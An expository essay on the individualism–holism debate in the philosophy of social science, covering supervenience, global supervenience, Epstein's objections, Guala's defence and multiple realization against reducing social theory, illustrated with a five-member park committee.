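# Individualism as Supervenience, Pettit's Two Axes, and Group Agency

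## What do individualists and holists disagree about, and what is supervenience?

In the philosophy of social science, individualism is a family of views on which the social world (states, markets, churches, committees) is in some sense nothing beyond individual people. Holists reject one or more of these views. The dispute is roughly as old as the social sciences. Around 1900, Émile Durkheim told sociologists to look for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, while Max Weber wanted them to start from what individuals do and mean. The philosopher Karl Popper and his student J. W. N. Watkins revived the dispute in the 1950s. It resumed around 1980, when Jon Elster and other "analytical Marxists" tried to rebuild Marx's theory on individual choices. Around the same time, philosophers of social science began using the technical notion of supervenience to say more exactly what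 "nothing beyond" might mean.

Suppose a town committee of five votes three to two to close a park at night. One question is what the decision consists in. It may consist only in what the five members did and thought, or in something more. A second question is what explains the decision. The members' beliefs and wishes may be enough, or the explanation may also have to mention a budget crisis or a new law. A third is whether a political scientist who works on town committees should study the members' motives, or the size of committees and the money they control. Individualists have answered all three questions, often together, but an answer to one does not commit anyone to an answer to the others.

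### Three individualist theses

Ontological individualism is the thesis that facts about individuals fix all social facts. Given everything that the people of the town do, believe and want, and how they stand to one another, there is only one possible answer to the question of what the committee decided. The economist Ludwig von Mises went further, writing in 1949 that the hangman, not the state, executes the criminal (quoted in Hodgson's *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*). The thesis does not require that claim. In *Supervenience and social entities*, the philosopher Daniel Little compares social entities to tables, which consist of bits of wood but still exist. Committees can be just as real, as long as two situations cannot differ in what a committee decided without also differing in some fact about people. Brian Epstein, one of the thesis's few opponents, conceded in *Ontological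 Individualism Reconsidered* (2009) that almost everyone accepts it in this form.

Explanatory individualism is the thesis that facts about individuals can fully explain social facts. Its many opponents, explanatory holists, hold that some good explanations cite social properties and that no explanation in terms of individuals can replace them. Julie Zahle's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "The unions protested because the government wanted to lower the minimum wage." Zahle also reports that hardly anyone now wants social explanations alone. Most holists accept explaining some things by individuals and others by institutions, so the dispute is over whether social science could in principle do without explanations that cite institutions.

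Methodological individualism is the rule that social science should seek explanations in terms of individuals. One could accept explanatory individualism and still think this a bad rule. Joseph Heath, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, discusses the steep fall in violent crime in the United States in the 1990s. New York and San Francisco policed in very different ways and saw similar falls, which counts against policing strategy as the cause. Suppose statisticians ruled out the other candidates too and traced the fall to a smaller share of young men in the population. They would have learned something important without knowing what any offender was thinking. Watkins called such results "half-way" explanations and reserved "rock-bottom" for accounts that start from people's dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations. But a half-way explanation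 can be true, and it may be all that a city government needs. One could also reject explanatory individualism and keep the methodological rule as a rule of thumb. Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, thinks this is the best that the rule's defenders can hope for. On this view, most credible social explanations include intentional agents, so it is useful to look at agents and the situations they face.

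Authors use the name "methodological individualism" in many other ways. Joseph Schumpeter, who coined it in 1908, meant only that pure economic theory starts from the individual, and he did not ask other social scientists to follow. Watkins used it for a mixture of ontology and explanation. Ylikoski thinks "explanatory individualism" would be the better label for the whole doctrine. In *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, Van Bouwel lists five questions that self-declared methodological individualists have addressed, including whether one can define "class" or "state" in individual terms and whether social entities can be agents. Philip Pettit had already distinguished two more in 1993, whether social laws override people's psychology and whether the capacity to think depends on other people. Using the name in the narrow sense, only for a rule about research, has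 the advantage of leaving the ontological and explanatory theses with their own names.

Confusing the theses leads to bad inferences, because the first is easy to accept and seems to imply the others. In 1952 Watkins started from what he called a truism, that all social phenomena are human creations, and inferred that social scientists can keep looking for explanations until they reach psychological terms. He soon conceded that the truism supported his principle but did not entail it. Van Bouwel calls the inference from composition to explanation the "ontological fallacy" and finds it again in a 2011 book. The inference is fallacious because the decision to close the park may consist only of what five people did, yet a list of what they did may explain it poorly. Van Bouwel accepts that ontology can affect which explanations a particular theory can offer. He objects to drawing the general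 inference in advance for all of social science.

### What an agent is

Weber's more particular reason for starting from individuals was that only they act. As Heath puts it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coughing is behaviour, while apologising afterwards is action, because the apology comes from a mental state with a content that an observer can understand. This suggests a working definition of an agent as something that has representations of how things are, has goals, and does what would serve those goals if the representations were correct. A committee member who believes that the noise at night comes from the park, wants quiet streets, and therefore votes to close the park is an agent in this sense.

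A group can have an interest in something without having it as a goal. Elster objected to Marxists who explained unemployment as serving the interests of capital by keeping wages down. Employers may well share that interest. But each employer gains by hiring another worker as long as the worker brings in more than he costs, while most of the benefit of low wages goes to rival firms. The shared interest therefore gives no single employer a reason to keep anyone unemployed, and Elster complained that these Marxists were positing a purpose that nobody had. Much of the individualists' suspicion of talk about what classes and nations "want" comes from cases like this.

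But the definition should not specify "human being." Economists and political scientists routinely treat firms, households and states as players in their models, and Ylikoski points out that individualists do not object, although Weber held that only individual persons can count as agents in sociology. We need an argument to decide whether the park committee is an agent over and above its five members.

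### Supervenience

Philosophers use the notion of supervenience to state ontological individualism. A-facts supervene on B-facts when there can be no difference in the A-facts without a difference in the B-facts. Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), imagine a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same blue and green patches as the original, because the arrangement of colours on a canvas supervenes on its microphysical make-up. Price and authorship do not supervene on that make-up, since the copy could sell for a different price and El Greco did not paint it.

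Philosophers usually test a claim of supervenience with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. The claim is true unless two cases, in the same world or in different ones, match in every B-respect but differ in some A-respect.

The committee gives a case small enough to count. Hold fixed who the members are, that all five vote yes or no, and that a simple majority decides. Write 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The motion passes exactly when

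v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ 3.

There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of votes, and each yields one result. No two worlds with the same five votes and the same rule can differ in whether the motion passes, so its passing supervenes on the votes. Mathematically, the result is a function of the votes.

The result does not determine the votes. Sixteen of the 32 patterns pass the motion: ten with three votes in favour, five with four, and one with all five. Knowing that the motion passed does not reveal which of the sixteen occurred, and even knowing that it passed by three to two leaves ten possibilities. Two members on opposite sides could swap votes without changing the result, so the votes do not supervene on the result. Philosophers usually have this one-way relation in mind when they say that one thing supervenes on another, and Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, advises readers to supply a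 silent "and not vice versa". But the definition also allows two things to supervene on each other, as the area of a circle and its radius do.

The word "can" in the definition matters as well. Suppose that throughout the committee's history, every motion the chair supported has passed and every motion she opposed has failed. The result has never differed without a difference in her vote. But the other four could have outvoted her, so the result does not supervene on her vote.

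Supervenience claims also differ in how strong a sense of "can" they use. Electrical and thermal conductivity in metals vary together by a law of nature, but under other laws they might vary independently. Supervenience that holds only by natural law is weaker than supervenience that holds whatever the laws of nature may be, and an ontological individualist needs the stronger kind. McLaughlin and Bennett note that even a dualist, who thinks mind and body are distinct, can accept that mental differences require physical ones as a matter of natural law. Similarly, someone who believed that a separate group spirit arises by natural law whenever people gather could accept the weaker kind of social supervenience without being an individualist.

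The idea of supervenience comes from ethics. G. E. Moore stated it in 1922 without using the word. R. M. Hare used the word in 1952, when he argued that if St Francis was good, a man exactly like him in circumstances and conduct must also be good. Donald Davidson applied the idea to the philosophy of mind in 1970, because it let him hold that the mental depends on the physical even though no strict laws reduce one to the other. Philosophers of social science likewise wanted to hold that the social world depends wholly on people without having to translate social theory into psychology.

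### What supervenience leaves out

Identity is a stronger relation than supervenience. If being A just is being B, then A supervenes on B, because everything supervenes on itself. But A can supervene on B without being identical to it. For example, whether a motion passes supervenes on how the members vote, yet passing is not the same thing as receiving yes votes from the first three members and no votes from the other two, since the motion could have passed in fifteen other ways.

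Supervenience also differs from causation, at least in the cases that interest individualists. A petition from the neighbours might cause a member to vote yes, and the petition comes before the vote. The five votes do not cause the majority in this way. Once they are cast, the majority exists, with no further process in between.

All parties agree that if A can be reduced to B, then A supervenes on B. Whether supervenience is also enough for reduction depends on what one requires of a reduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* recounts David Lewis's example of a picture made of a million light and dark pixels, which he thought reduces to the pixels because it supervenes on them. Philosophers who require more, such as a definition of the A-terms in B-terms, tend to appeal to multiple realization, the fact that many different arrangements of individuals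 can produce the same social property. But multiple realization does not by itself rule out such a definition. In the committee example, sixteen voting patterns realize "the motion passed", yet "at least three members voted yes" defines it under the majority rule. So the fact that one cannot recover the votes from the result does not prove that the result cannot be reduced to the votes.

Supervenience's most important limit is that it is a pattern and doesn't explain why the pattern holds. Bennett quotes Simon Blackburn on this: "What is interesting is the reason why it holds." Some supervenience claims are true but explain nothing. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because the sum cannot vary and so cannot vary while the colour stays the same. The motion's passing supervenes on its failing, because one cannot change unless the other does. Nobody would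 say that the T-shirt makes the sum true or that the failure makes the motion pass. The committee's result supervenes on its members' votes because the majority rule turns votes into results. Nobody can write down the corresponding function for a religion or a recession, so an individualist who asserts supervenience there asserts only that some function exists.

Supervenience is a one-sided test of ontological individualism. If facts about people make the social facts what they are, then the social facts supervene on them, so one counterexample to supervenience would refute individualism. But even if there were no counterexamples, it would not follow that facts about people make the social facts what they are.

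Individualists and holists also disagree about which facts count as facts about individuals and so belong in the base, among the B-facts. The count of 32 patterns held the membership and the majority rule fixed. Under a two-thirds rule, the same three-to-two vote would defeat the motion. The five votes alone therefore don't determine the outcome, and the individualist has to add the rule and the fact that these five people are the members. Zahle observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that individualists tend to count roles and norms as individual, since persons occupy the roles and believe in the norms, while holists count them as social, and that the two sides often talk past each other as a result. Hodgson makes a similar point about relations. He argues that nobody has ever explained a social phenomenon by individuals alone, and that adding the relations between them means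 adding social structure. Most individualists answer that they always meant to include relations, and Watkins's definition mentioned them.

Deciding which properties count as individual seems a more serious difficulty than any in the formal definition. If the base includes properties such as "is a member of the committee", supervenience is easy to establish, because part of the social world is already in the base. It fails if the base is restricted to what goes on inside the five members' heads. Ylikoski concludes that we cannot evaluate the claim that the social supervenes on individual properties without agreeing on which properties those are. Extending the base over a wider area, however, need not add social properties to it. Bennett gives the example of a dollar bill, which is a dollar because of who printed it and where, and inspecting the paper and ink cannot establish those facts.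 The committee's authority likewise depends on people outside the room, such as the voters and officials who set it up. For facts of this sort, philosophers compare whole possible worlds instead of single things, and call the resulting relation global supervenience.

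## Can individualism be stated as global supervenience?

Gregory Currie stated individualism in terms of whole worlds in "Individualism and Global Supervenience" (1984). He used political office to show why a simpler, person-by-person version fails. That version requires two people who think and do the same things to have the same social characteristics. In a passage that Daniel Little quotes in *Supervenience and the social*, Currie wrote that his being Prime Minister "is not just a matter of what I think and do", because it also depends on what others think and do.

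Suppose that a parliament elects the Prime Minister while both candidates are asleep, and that the winner takes office as soon as the last vote is cast. In one possible world the last member votes for Mary, and in another he votes for her rival. Nothing in Mary's head, body or conduct differs between the two worlds at that moment, yet she is Prime Minister in only one of them, so person-by-person supervenience fails. A weaker version, which compares only people within the same world, also fails, because a woman on the other side of the earth could by coincidence match Mary in every thought and movement without any parliament having elected her. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* corrects some earlier arguments on this point but agrees that person-by-person supervenience fails for a broad range of social properties.

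The same is true of much more ordinary social facts. Francesco Guala's *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* (2022) quotes Currie's example of a man named Smith who wants to vote and raises his arm. Currie counted the wish and the movement as individual facts about Smith. His voting is a social fact about him, because raising an arm with that wish amounts to voting only in a certain social setting.

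### The global thesis

Currie's answer was that "the totality of individual facts" determines the totality of social facts. Let I(w) be the pattern of individual facts across the whole of a world w, that is, which people have which individual properties and how they stand to one another. Let S(w) be the pattern of social facts across the same world. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as typical, the thesis is then:

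for all possible worlds w₁ and w₂, if I(w₁) = I(w₂), then S(w₁) = S(w₂).

Mary's case is not a counterexample to global supervenience, because one member of parliament votes differently in the two worlds. A counterexample would need two worlds that match in everything about every individual but still differ in some social fact.

Epstein (2014), in *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, points out that someone who accepts the global thesis need not say which individual properties correspond to being an investment bank or having cashed a cheque. But this also makes the thesis weak, since it leaves open whose thoughts and actions fix the facts about a given group. For example, it allows the park committee of the previous section to close the park in one world and keep it open in another, even if its five members and everyone else in town think and do exactly the same in both, as long as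 a stranger on another continent drinks tea in one and coffee in the other. No individualist believes that the committee's decision could depend on the stranger's drink in this way.

Jaegwon Kim raised this sort of worry about mind and matter, and concluded that global supervenience is too weak to be an interesting relation of dependence. Paull and Sider (1992), in *In Defense of Global Supervenience*, replied that his arguments are unsound. The thesis covers all possible worlds, so a pair of worlds that looks compatible with it may commit us to further worlds that are not. They relied on the principle that every object has a duplicate, with the same intrinsic properties, that exists alone in some other world. (An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of what else exists.)

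We can adapt the argument to the committee by imagining, for each of the two worlds, duplicates of everyone except the stranger, with nobody else around. The two duplicate populations match in every individual respect, so by the global thesis their committees decided the same way. If a committee's decision is intrinsic to the population without the stranger, the original committees must also have decided the same way, and the tea case is impossible. The global thesis therefore has local consequences, but we can derive them only if we already know which people a decision depends on.

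### Weak, intermediate and strong

The formula also leaves it unclear what it means for two worlds to have the same pattern, given that different people may live in them. Sider (1999), in *Global Supervenience and Identity across Times and Worlds*, compares worlds by pairing their inhabitants one to one. A pairing preserves a property if those who have it always go with others who have it, and those who lack it with others who lack it. It preserves a relation in the same way. This gives more than one version of the global thesis:

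- **Weak:** if some pairing preserves everything individual, then some pairing, possibly a different one, preserves everything social.
- **Intermediate:** if some pairing preserves everything individual, then at least one pairing preserves everything individual and everything social.
- **Strong:** every pairing that preserves everything individual also preserves everything social.

Sider distinguished the weak and strong versions of global supervenience, and Shagrir (2002) added the intermediate version in *Global supervenience, coincident entities and anti-individualism*. Currie's remark about totalities is compatible with all three.

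Suppose a world has only ever contained two people, Ann and Bea. They are alike in body, thought and conduct, and each stands to the other exactly as the other stands to her. Ann is the chair of their committee and Bea is not. The definitions allow us to compare this world with itself. Pairing each woman with herself preserves everything, which satisfies the weak and intermediate theses. Pairing each woman with the other also preserves everything individual, because the two don't differ in any individual respect, but it pairs a chair with someone who is not a chair. The strong thesis therefore implies that such a world is impossible.

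An individualist should probably welcome that implication. Nothing anybody has thought or done distinguishes Ann from Bea, so if Ann is the chair, something other than individual facts makes her so. Karen Bennett objects that philosophers have always taken global supervenience to allow two things in one world to differ in their A-properties without differing in their B-properties. But the strong thesis does allow this in the cases that troubled Currie. Mary and her distant double can differ in office because no pairing that matches one with the other preserves their relations to the members of parliament.

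The weak thesis is too weak for the individualist. In a modified example, Ann wants to be chair and is, while Bea does not want the job. A second world has the same pattern of wishes, but its chair is the woman who does not want the job. The weak thesis allows both worlds because each contains one chair and one other person, so chair can be paired with chair. Leuenberger (2009) makes the general objection in *What Is Global Supervenience?* that, under the weak thesis, the base fixes how many things have a property but not which things have it.

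The intermediate thesis handles that case correctly but has a stranger defect, which is that it can hold for each of two properties separately and fail for the two together. Leuenberger demonstrates this with the tallest giraffe and the smartest animal, but offices work equally well. Of the two people who are alike in every individual respect, one might be both chair and treasurer in one world, while in another world each holds one office. Some pairing of people across the worlds preserves who is chair, and some pairing preserves who is treasurer, but no pairing preserves both. So individual facts could fix who holds each office, in the intermediate sense, without fixing who holds the two together. An individualist therefore could not show that individual facts fix all social facts by checking one office at a time.

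The strong version avoids this defect but has another when one pairs groups as well as people. Leuenberger notes that if numbers have no fundamental properties, swapping seven with nine and leaving everything else in place preserves every fundamental property but not the property of being prime. Committees can raise the same problem. Suppose the same five people make up the parks committee and the finance committee, and the base contains only properties of people and relations between them. Swapping the committees preserves the whole base but pairs a committee that closed the park with one that did not. The individualist can avoid the problem by pairing only people and restating facts about committees as facts about their members, for example that these five belong to a committee that closed the park.

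Shagrir argues in *Strong global supervenience is valuable* (2009) that the strong thesis is not equivalent to the person-by-person thesis when the facts in question are relations, such as who employs whom. He argues that this is so even if relational properties, such as "being someone for whom most members of parliament voted", count among Mary's own properties. His survey *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited* (2013) concludes that strong global supervenience is the most advantageous notion of supervenience. Sider's results show that if it holds, every social property coincides in all possible worlds with some property built from individual properties and relations, although the description of that property might be infinitely long. Harold Kincaid, who also stated individualism in terms of supervenience, denied that dependence of this general kind makes social theory reducible.

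### What belongs in the base

All of these versions leave I(w) unspecified. The narrowest candidate includes only people's intrinsic properties, such as their neural states, bodily structure and physical behaviour. These are plainly not social, so a thesis with this base would be substantial. It also survives a popular objection, Hodgson's claim (described in the previous section) that individuals without relations cannot make up a society. Epstein replies that some relations follow from intrinsic properties alone. If Bob is six feet tall and Carol is five foot eight, nothing further is needed for Bob to be four inches taller. Even the fact that Bob learned to think through upbringing and schooling might supervene on the intrinsic properties of the whole population, so pointing out that society involves relations does not show that the base is too narrow.

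Still, intrinsic properties are very unlikely to be enough. The same words can make a conversation when two people are within earshot but not when they are a mile apart. Adding spatial relations, and relations such as hearing and touching, solves this while conceding little to critics of individualism. Adding relations like buying from someone concedes more, because a purchase involves money and prices as well as two people. Hodgson counts such relations to social structures as part of the interaction between individuals, because he takes structures to be patterns of interacting individuals. Epstein answers that this is little more than a restatement of ontological individualism. Someone who uses it to choose the base has assumed what the thesis was supposed to establish.

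Beliefs raise a related problem. The individualist wants the base to include the belief that the chair has called a vote, and not only the state of somebody's neurons. But many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam, think that what a person believes depends partly on things outside the person. If those things include the practices of a community, then putting beliefs in the base also puts part of the social world in it. Little, who defended ontological individualism for years, writes in *Is Ontological Individualism Still a Viable Social Ontology* (2023) that he is no longer entirely confident in it, because he also thinks that people are "socially constituted". This threatens individualism only if belonging to a community is part of what having the belief consists in. If communities only cause people to think as they do, the resulting beliefs can still be individual facts.

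The supervenience base must also include facts about people who have died. Suppose that a town owns its park because a landowner left it to the town in 1890. Two worlds could match in everything that living people think, remember and do, even though the will was genuine in one and forged by a clerk in the other. The town owns the park only in the first world, so facts about living people do not determine who owns it. Epstein's formulation avoids this counterexample by covering individual properties "present and historical", since the two worlds differ in what the landowner and the clerk did. On this formulation, people alive today do not by themselves determine today's social facts, and interviewing all of them might not reveal who owns the park.

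There are also reasons to include physical surroundings in the base. Epstein mentions that people cannot exchange goods without goods, or talk without air or some other medium between them. One might therefore count having a certain bundle of goods as an individual property. But an individualist cannot count every property that a person has in virtue of the rest of the world. Epstein's example is the property of being such that Spain is close to defaulting on its debt. Everybody had that property in 2012, whether or not they had heard of Spain's debt. If the base included such properties, the global thesis would be trivially true. Epstein recommends first deciding on independent grounds which properties are individual, and then asking whether the social facts supervene on them.

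### Epstein's objection

Epstein had argued in 2009 that no choice of base will work. Either the base is too narrow and the thesis is false, or it is wide enough but no longer has anything in particular to do with individuals. One of his cases is the 2000 American presidential election. George W. Bush's victory depended on the count in Florida, where tabulating machines failed to count many punch-card ballots whose holes were incomplete. Epstein observes that the thickness of a card, or the presence of a hole in it, is not a property of any person.

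This case gives a pair of worlds in which every voter has the same intentions and pushes the stylus with the same force, and every official does the same things. In one world the card is slightly thinner, so more of the chads fall out and the machines register a majority for the other candidate. If the law awards the election to whoever has the most registered votes, the winner differs even though all the individual facts up to that point are the same. An individualist could object that people soon read the totals and react to them, so the worlds come to differ in individual facts. But then the winner on election night would depend on what people found out the next morning, which is a strange thing for an individualist to say. The objection would also fail if nobody ever found out.

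The natural repair is to add the ballots to the base, as part of the voters' surroundings. Epstein replies that nearby surroundings are not enough. For example, someone can be an environmental criminal because of facts that were far away and unknown to them at the time. Almost any physical thing could matter to some social fact in this way, so the base has to include the whole physical world. The thesis is then equivalent to physicalism, the view that everything supervenes on the physical facts. Physicalism may well be true, but it gives individuals no special role, so a holist who thinks that institutions shape people more than the reverse can accept it too.

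In 2014 Epstein offered an explanation of why individualism nevertheless seems obvious. In his town, blue plastic cans on the pavement are recycling bins and black ones are for other rubbish. People's attitudes and habits put this rule in place, or in his term "anchor" it. But whether a particular object is a recycling bin depends on whether it meets the rule's condition, which is about blue plastic. So one can believe that people alone make the rules of social life ("anchor individualism") and still deny that facts about people alone fix which things satisfy them. In the Florida case, likewise, people made the electoral law, and the law made the winner depend on pieces of card. Epstein thinks the two kinds of individualism are in tension, because the rules people make so often mention things other than people.

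Little finds the 2009 argument convincing on its own terms but doubts that much follows from it. He thinks sociologists can go on tracing social outcomes to what people do, as long as they stop describing their strategy in terms of supervenience. This seems right about research, but it concedes the point about ontology, which other individualists have been less willing to do.

### Guala's defence

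Some individualists reply that they meant to exclude group minds and class interests that exist independently of people, not ordinary objects such as cards, cans and ballots. Guala calls this position "extended individualism" and finds support for it in Watkins, who held in 1959 that only people cause anything in history, but counted their material resources and surroundings along with them. Guala has some sympathy with the position, but he also quotes several individualists who defined their view more narrowly. In any case, it is an incomplete answer to Epstein because it leaves open how much of the environment belongs in the supervenience base.

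Guala's own defence keeps the base narrow and limits which social properties must supervene on it. He argues that individualists are committed only to a claim about "projectible" properties, the ones that support prediction and explanation in social science. He borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Shapiro. Steel and aluminium corkscrews both pull corks because they are rigid, so a theory of corkscrews can ignore the metal. In the same way, he thinks, social science ignores most of the physical details that Epstein's examples rely on. Guala traces the problem partly to Currie's definition of social facts, which included any action with social significance. Smith's vote is a social fact by that definition, but raised arms matter little to theories of voting.

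Guala applies this to a case from Epstein's book *The Ant Trap* (2015). A power spike at night breaks the refrigerators in a number of Starbucks cafés, the milk spoils, and the company, which was already struggling and underinsured, becomes insolvent while its owners and accountants are asleep. Guala answers that economic theory deals with revenues, costs and profitability, and treats the power spike only as the trigger that changed them. The company's capacity to generate value is what matters, and standard economics treats value as a property that depends on individuals. He makes a similar point about technology, which economists tend to equate with knowledge. Actor-network theory, a school of sociology that puts microbes and railways in the same networks as people, looks like a better case for Epstein, but its proponents do not aim at causal generalizations.

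With this defence, Guala claims to show only that examples like Epstein's do not refute ontological individualism, not that it is true. Even so, the defence has a considerable drawback. Currie's thesis was about the totality of social facts, which surely includes who won the election of 2000, and Guala's individualist has no general account of what fixes that fact.

The defence is also less secure in the Starbucks case than it first appears. Insolvency itself looks like a projectible property, since one can predict closures and layoffs from it. Economists can make such predictions without mentioning the spike, but the company's capacity to generate value still depends on working refrigerators as well as on what customers want, even if a theory ignores the refrigerators. Guala allows that a critic could reject the economists' conception of value, but he replies that the critic must then produce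 a better social science in which material properties are part of the explanation. *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) proposes two more direct responses to Epstein's objection from physical factors. On Guala's approach, though, whether individualism is true depends on which properties successful social theories turn out to need, so imagined pairs of worlds cannot settle it.

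## If individuals fix the social facts, can social theory be reduced to theory about individuals?

Even if Epstein is wrong and facts about individuals do fix all the social facts, it may not follow that theories about individuals could in principle replace theories about classes, churches and governments. Popper did advise social scientists never to "be satisfied by an explanation in terms of so-called 'collectives'", as Steven Lukes (1968) quotes him in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*.

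Kincaid (1986), in *Reduction, Explanation, and Individualism*, accepted that individuals fix the social facts but denied that social theory reduces to a theory about individuals. He thought that individuals "exhaust the social world", because every social entity is either an individual or a sum of individuals. Hansson Wahlberg (2017) quotes and attacks this line in *Why the social sciences are irreducible*. Kincaid also denied that supervenience guarantees a full explanation of social facts in terms of individuals. The two denials need separate arguments, since someone might explain every social event by citing individuals without finding a term about individuals that corresponds to a social term like "bureaucracy".

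### What a reduction requires

Most of the debate uses a model of reduction that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel published in 1961. On this model, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other theory's laws together with statements, now usually called bridge laws, that connect the two vocabularies. To reduce social theory to theory about individuals, bridge laws must link each social term to a description of individuals that applies, as a matter of law, in exactly the same cases. The social laws must then follow from these bridge laws and the laws about individuals.

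As Zahle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bridge law need only connect a social term with terms about individuals, not translate it. Physicists can connect the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, even though "temperature" does not mean "average kinetic energy of the molecules". In 1955 Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out that one cannot define "bank teller" without mentioning banks, or "bank" without mentioning legal tender and contracts, and so on. This may show that social terms are untranslatable, but it does not rule out bridge laws.

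The park committee is a simple case where we can carry out the reduction. The social law to be reduced is that a motion passes if most members want it to. The law about individuals is that members vote for what they want (ignoring tactical voting). The bridge law is that a motion passes if and only if at least three of the five members vote yes. If most members want the motion to pass, at least three do, so at least three vote yes and it passes. The other two laws therefore imply the social law, and together they explain everything about the committee that the social law was supposed to explain.

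This reduction is easy partly because the theory covers only one committee with one rule. The reduction also uses the words "member" and "vote", which a critic might not accept as descriptions of individuals.

### Multiple realization

Kincaid argued that reduction fails in the social sciences for much the same reasons it fails for the mind. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had argued that creatures with very different physical make-ups can share a mental state, so no single physical description matches it. Kincaid made the same argument about "revolution", "bureaucracy" and "peer group". The clerks in one bureaucracy may obey because they fear dismissal, and those in another because they believe in the law. Terms that pick things out by their function are especially likely to cover such varied cases. Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson, whom Kim quotes in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics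 of Reduction* (1992), included the functional terms of social theory among those that may be impossible to define in physical terms for this reason.

The bridge law for such a term would have to be a list:

x is a bureaucracy if and only if x is P₁, or P₂, or P₃, or …

Each P describes one arrangement of individuals. Fodor called lists of this kind "wild disjunctions".

For the committee, we can write out the list, with one entry for each of the 16 voting patterns (out of 32) that pass a motion. With any odd number n of members, exactly half of the 2ⁿ patterns pass a motion, because reversing every vote reverses the outcome. The list therefore has 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries, which is 64 for seven members, 1,024 for eleven, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for an assembly of 101.

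These large numbers are weak evidence against reduction. "At least 51 members voted yes" covers all 1.3 × 10³⁰ voting patterns. A long list is an obstacle to reduction only if its entries have nothing in common that a theory about individuals can describe.

The reduction is harder for committees in general than for this one. If the rule is unanimity, only one of the 32 patterns passes a motion. If the chair alone decides, sixteen do, but in five of those the majority voted no. A rule for five voters is any way of assigning "passes" or "fails" to each of the 32 patterns, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules, most of them absurd. Committees also vote by raising hands, marking papers or keeping quiet when the chair asks for objections. No count of yes votes identifies approval in all these cases. Every approval does satisfy the committee's own rule, but "the committee's own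 rule" looks like a social term.

### Could the list serve as a law?

An individualist might accept the list and use it as it stands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* divides criticisms of the same reply in the philosophy of mind into metaphysical objections and objections about laws.

The metaphysical criticism is that a list does not name a single property. Approval cannot be identical both to a pattern in which the chair voted yes and to one in which she voted no, since the two patterns would then be identical to each other. According to Fodor, approval cannot be identical to the whole list either, because "P₁ or P₂ or P₃" does not describe a genuine kind of thing.

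The criticism about laws is easier to apply to social science. Suppose political scientists study fifty committees that voted by show of hands to close a park, and find that officials locked the gates each time. They have some reason to expect the same result after a secret ballot if they think of the fifty cases as approvals, but not if they think of them only as entries on a list, because those entries give no support to the ones that have not yet come up. Fodor and Kincaid both argued that generalizations over such lists do not support the right counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently. For example, we cannot infer from a record of the patterns that have so far led to locked gates whether the officials would still have locked them if one supporter had changed places with one opponent.

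But the list and the social term cover exactly the same cases. If the entries have nothing relevant in common, it is puzzling that the social term should do better in a law. Hansson Wahlberg notes, citing Kim, that the argument against reduction has to assume that the social term expresses a genuine kind. If the entries do have something in common, the individualist can hope to describe it. In the park example, a good candidate is the officials' belief that the committee has approved the closure, which is a fact about people. It isn't quite the same fact as approval, since officials can be misinformed, but it may well predict locked gates better than approval does.

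*Is multiple realizability a valid argument against methodological individualism?* (2017) raises the related objection that relying on multiple realization makes it impossible to identify social entities. This seems too strong for committees, which we can recognize by their statutes and minutes. The objection has more force for something like a revolution. Anyone who holds that revolutions have no describable feature in common at the level of individuals should explain how historians distinguish them from riots.

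Whether a social property has multiple realizations is an empirical question, because supervenience allows them but does not require them. Bradie (2016) reports in *Individualism and Holism in the Social Sciences* that Kincaid's later work treats the whole dispute between individualists and holists as empirical. If so, examples like "bureaucracy" give us a reason to expect that reduction will fail, but organization theorists could overturn that reason by finding a feature that all its realizations share.

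### Context and presupposition

A bridge law can also fail because one description of individuals fits several social facts. Three raised hands may pass a motion in one setting and be offers to make tea in another, as with Smith's raised arm in Currie's example. Hansson Wahlberg accepts that the conditions for being a committee or a government have to mention non-members and laws. So the entries on the list become longer as well as more numerous, and global supervenience doesn't limit their length, because it compares whole worlds.

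Context alone doesn't refute individualism, because the individualist can reply that the context consists of more people, whom the description can also include. For example, the town council set up the committee, but the council members' acts are also acts of individuals. This reply works only if one can describe those acts without words like "council", which leads to the problem of presupposition.

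The bridge law for the park committee mentioned members and votes, and both words may presuppose that there is a committee. Lukes had made the same argument about words like "inmate", which he thought make sense only within a theory that also contains words like "prison". A reduction does not eliminate social facts if its description of individuals presupposes them.

The objections from presupposition and multiple realization are stronger together. In *Eliminativism and Methodological Individualism*, Kincaid (1990) replied to the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela that the reductions on offer either presuppose social terms or do not avoid multiple realization. There may be a trade-off between these problems. If the individualist describes only movements and sounds, the description is free of social content, but the list of possible descriptions is endless. The phrase "the people entitled to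 decide did so in the way their rule prescribes" covers every committee, but "entitled" and "rule" may bring the social facts back in.

### How much may the individualist describe?

Zahle (2003) objects to this trade-off in *The individualism-holism debate on intertheoretic reduction and the argument from multiple realization*, arguing that the force of the argument from multiple realization depends on which descriptions the individualist may use. She thinks that, on a plausible version of individualism, the argument fails to show that reduction is highly unlikely. Other obstacles may remain, so she concludes that the prospects for reduction are uncertain.

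One could, for example, let the individualist use words that apply to one person at a time, such as "teacher", "inmate" and "president". Hansson Wahlberg allows this and reports that philosophers now often do. He forbids only words for wholes made up of many people, such as "team" or "church", and only when the theory itself refers to such wholes. The individualist may still write that the neighbours believe in a committee, because they could believe in one that does not exist. With this vocabulary the small reduction above succeeds, and so, probably, does the reduction of quite a lot of theory about voting.

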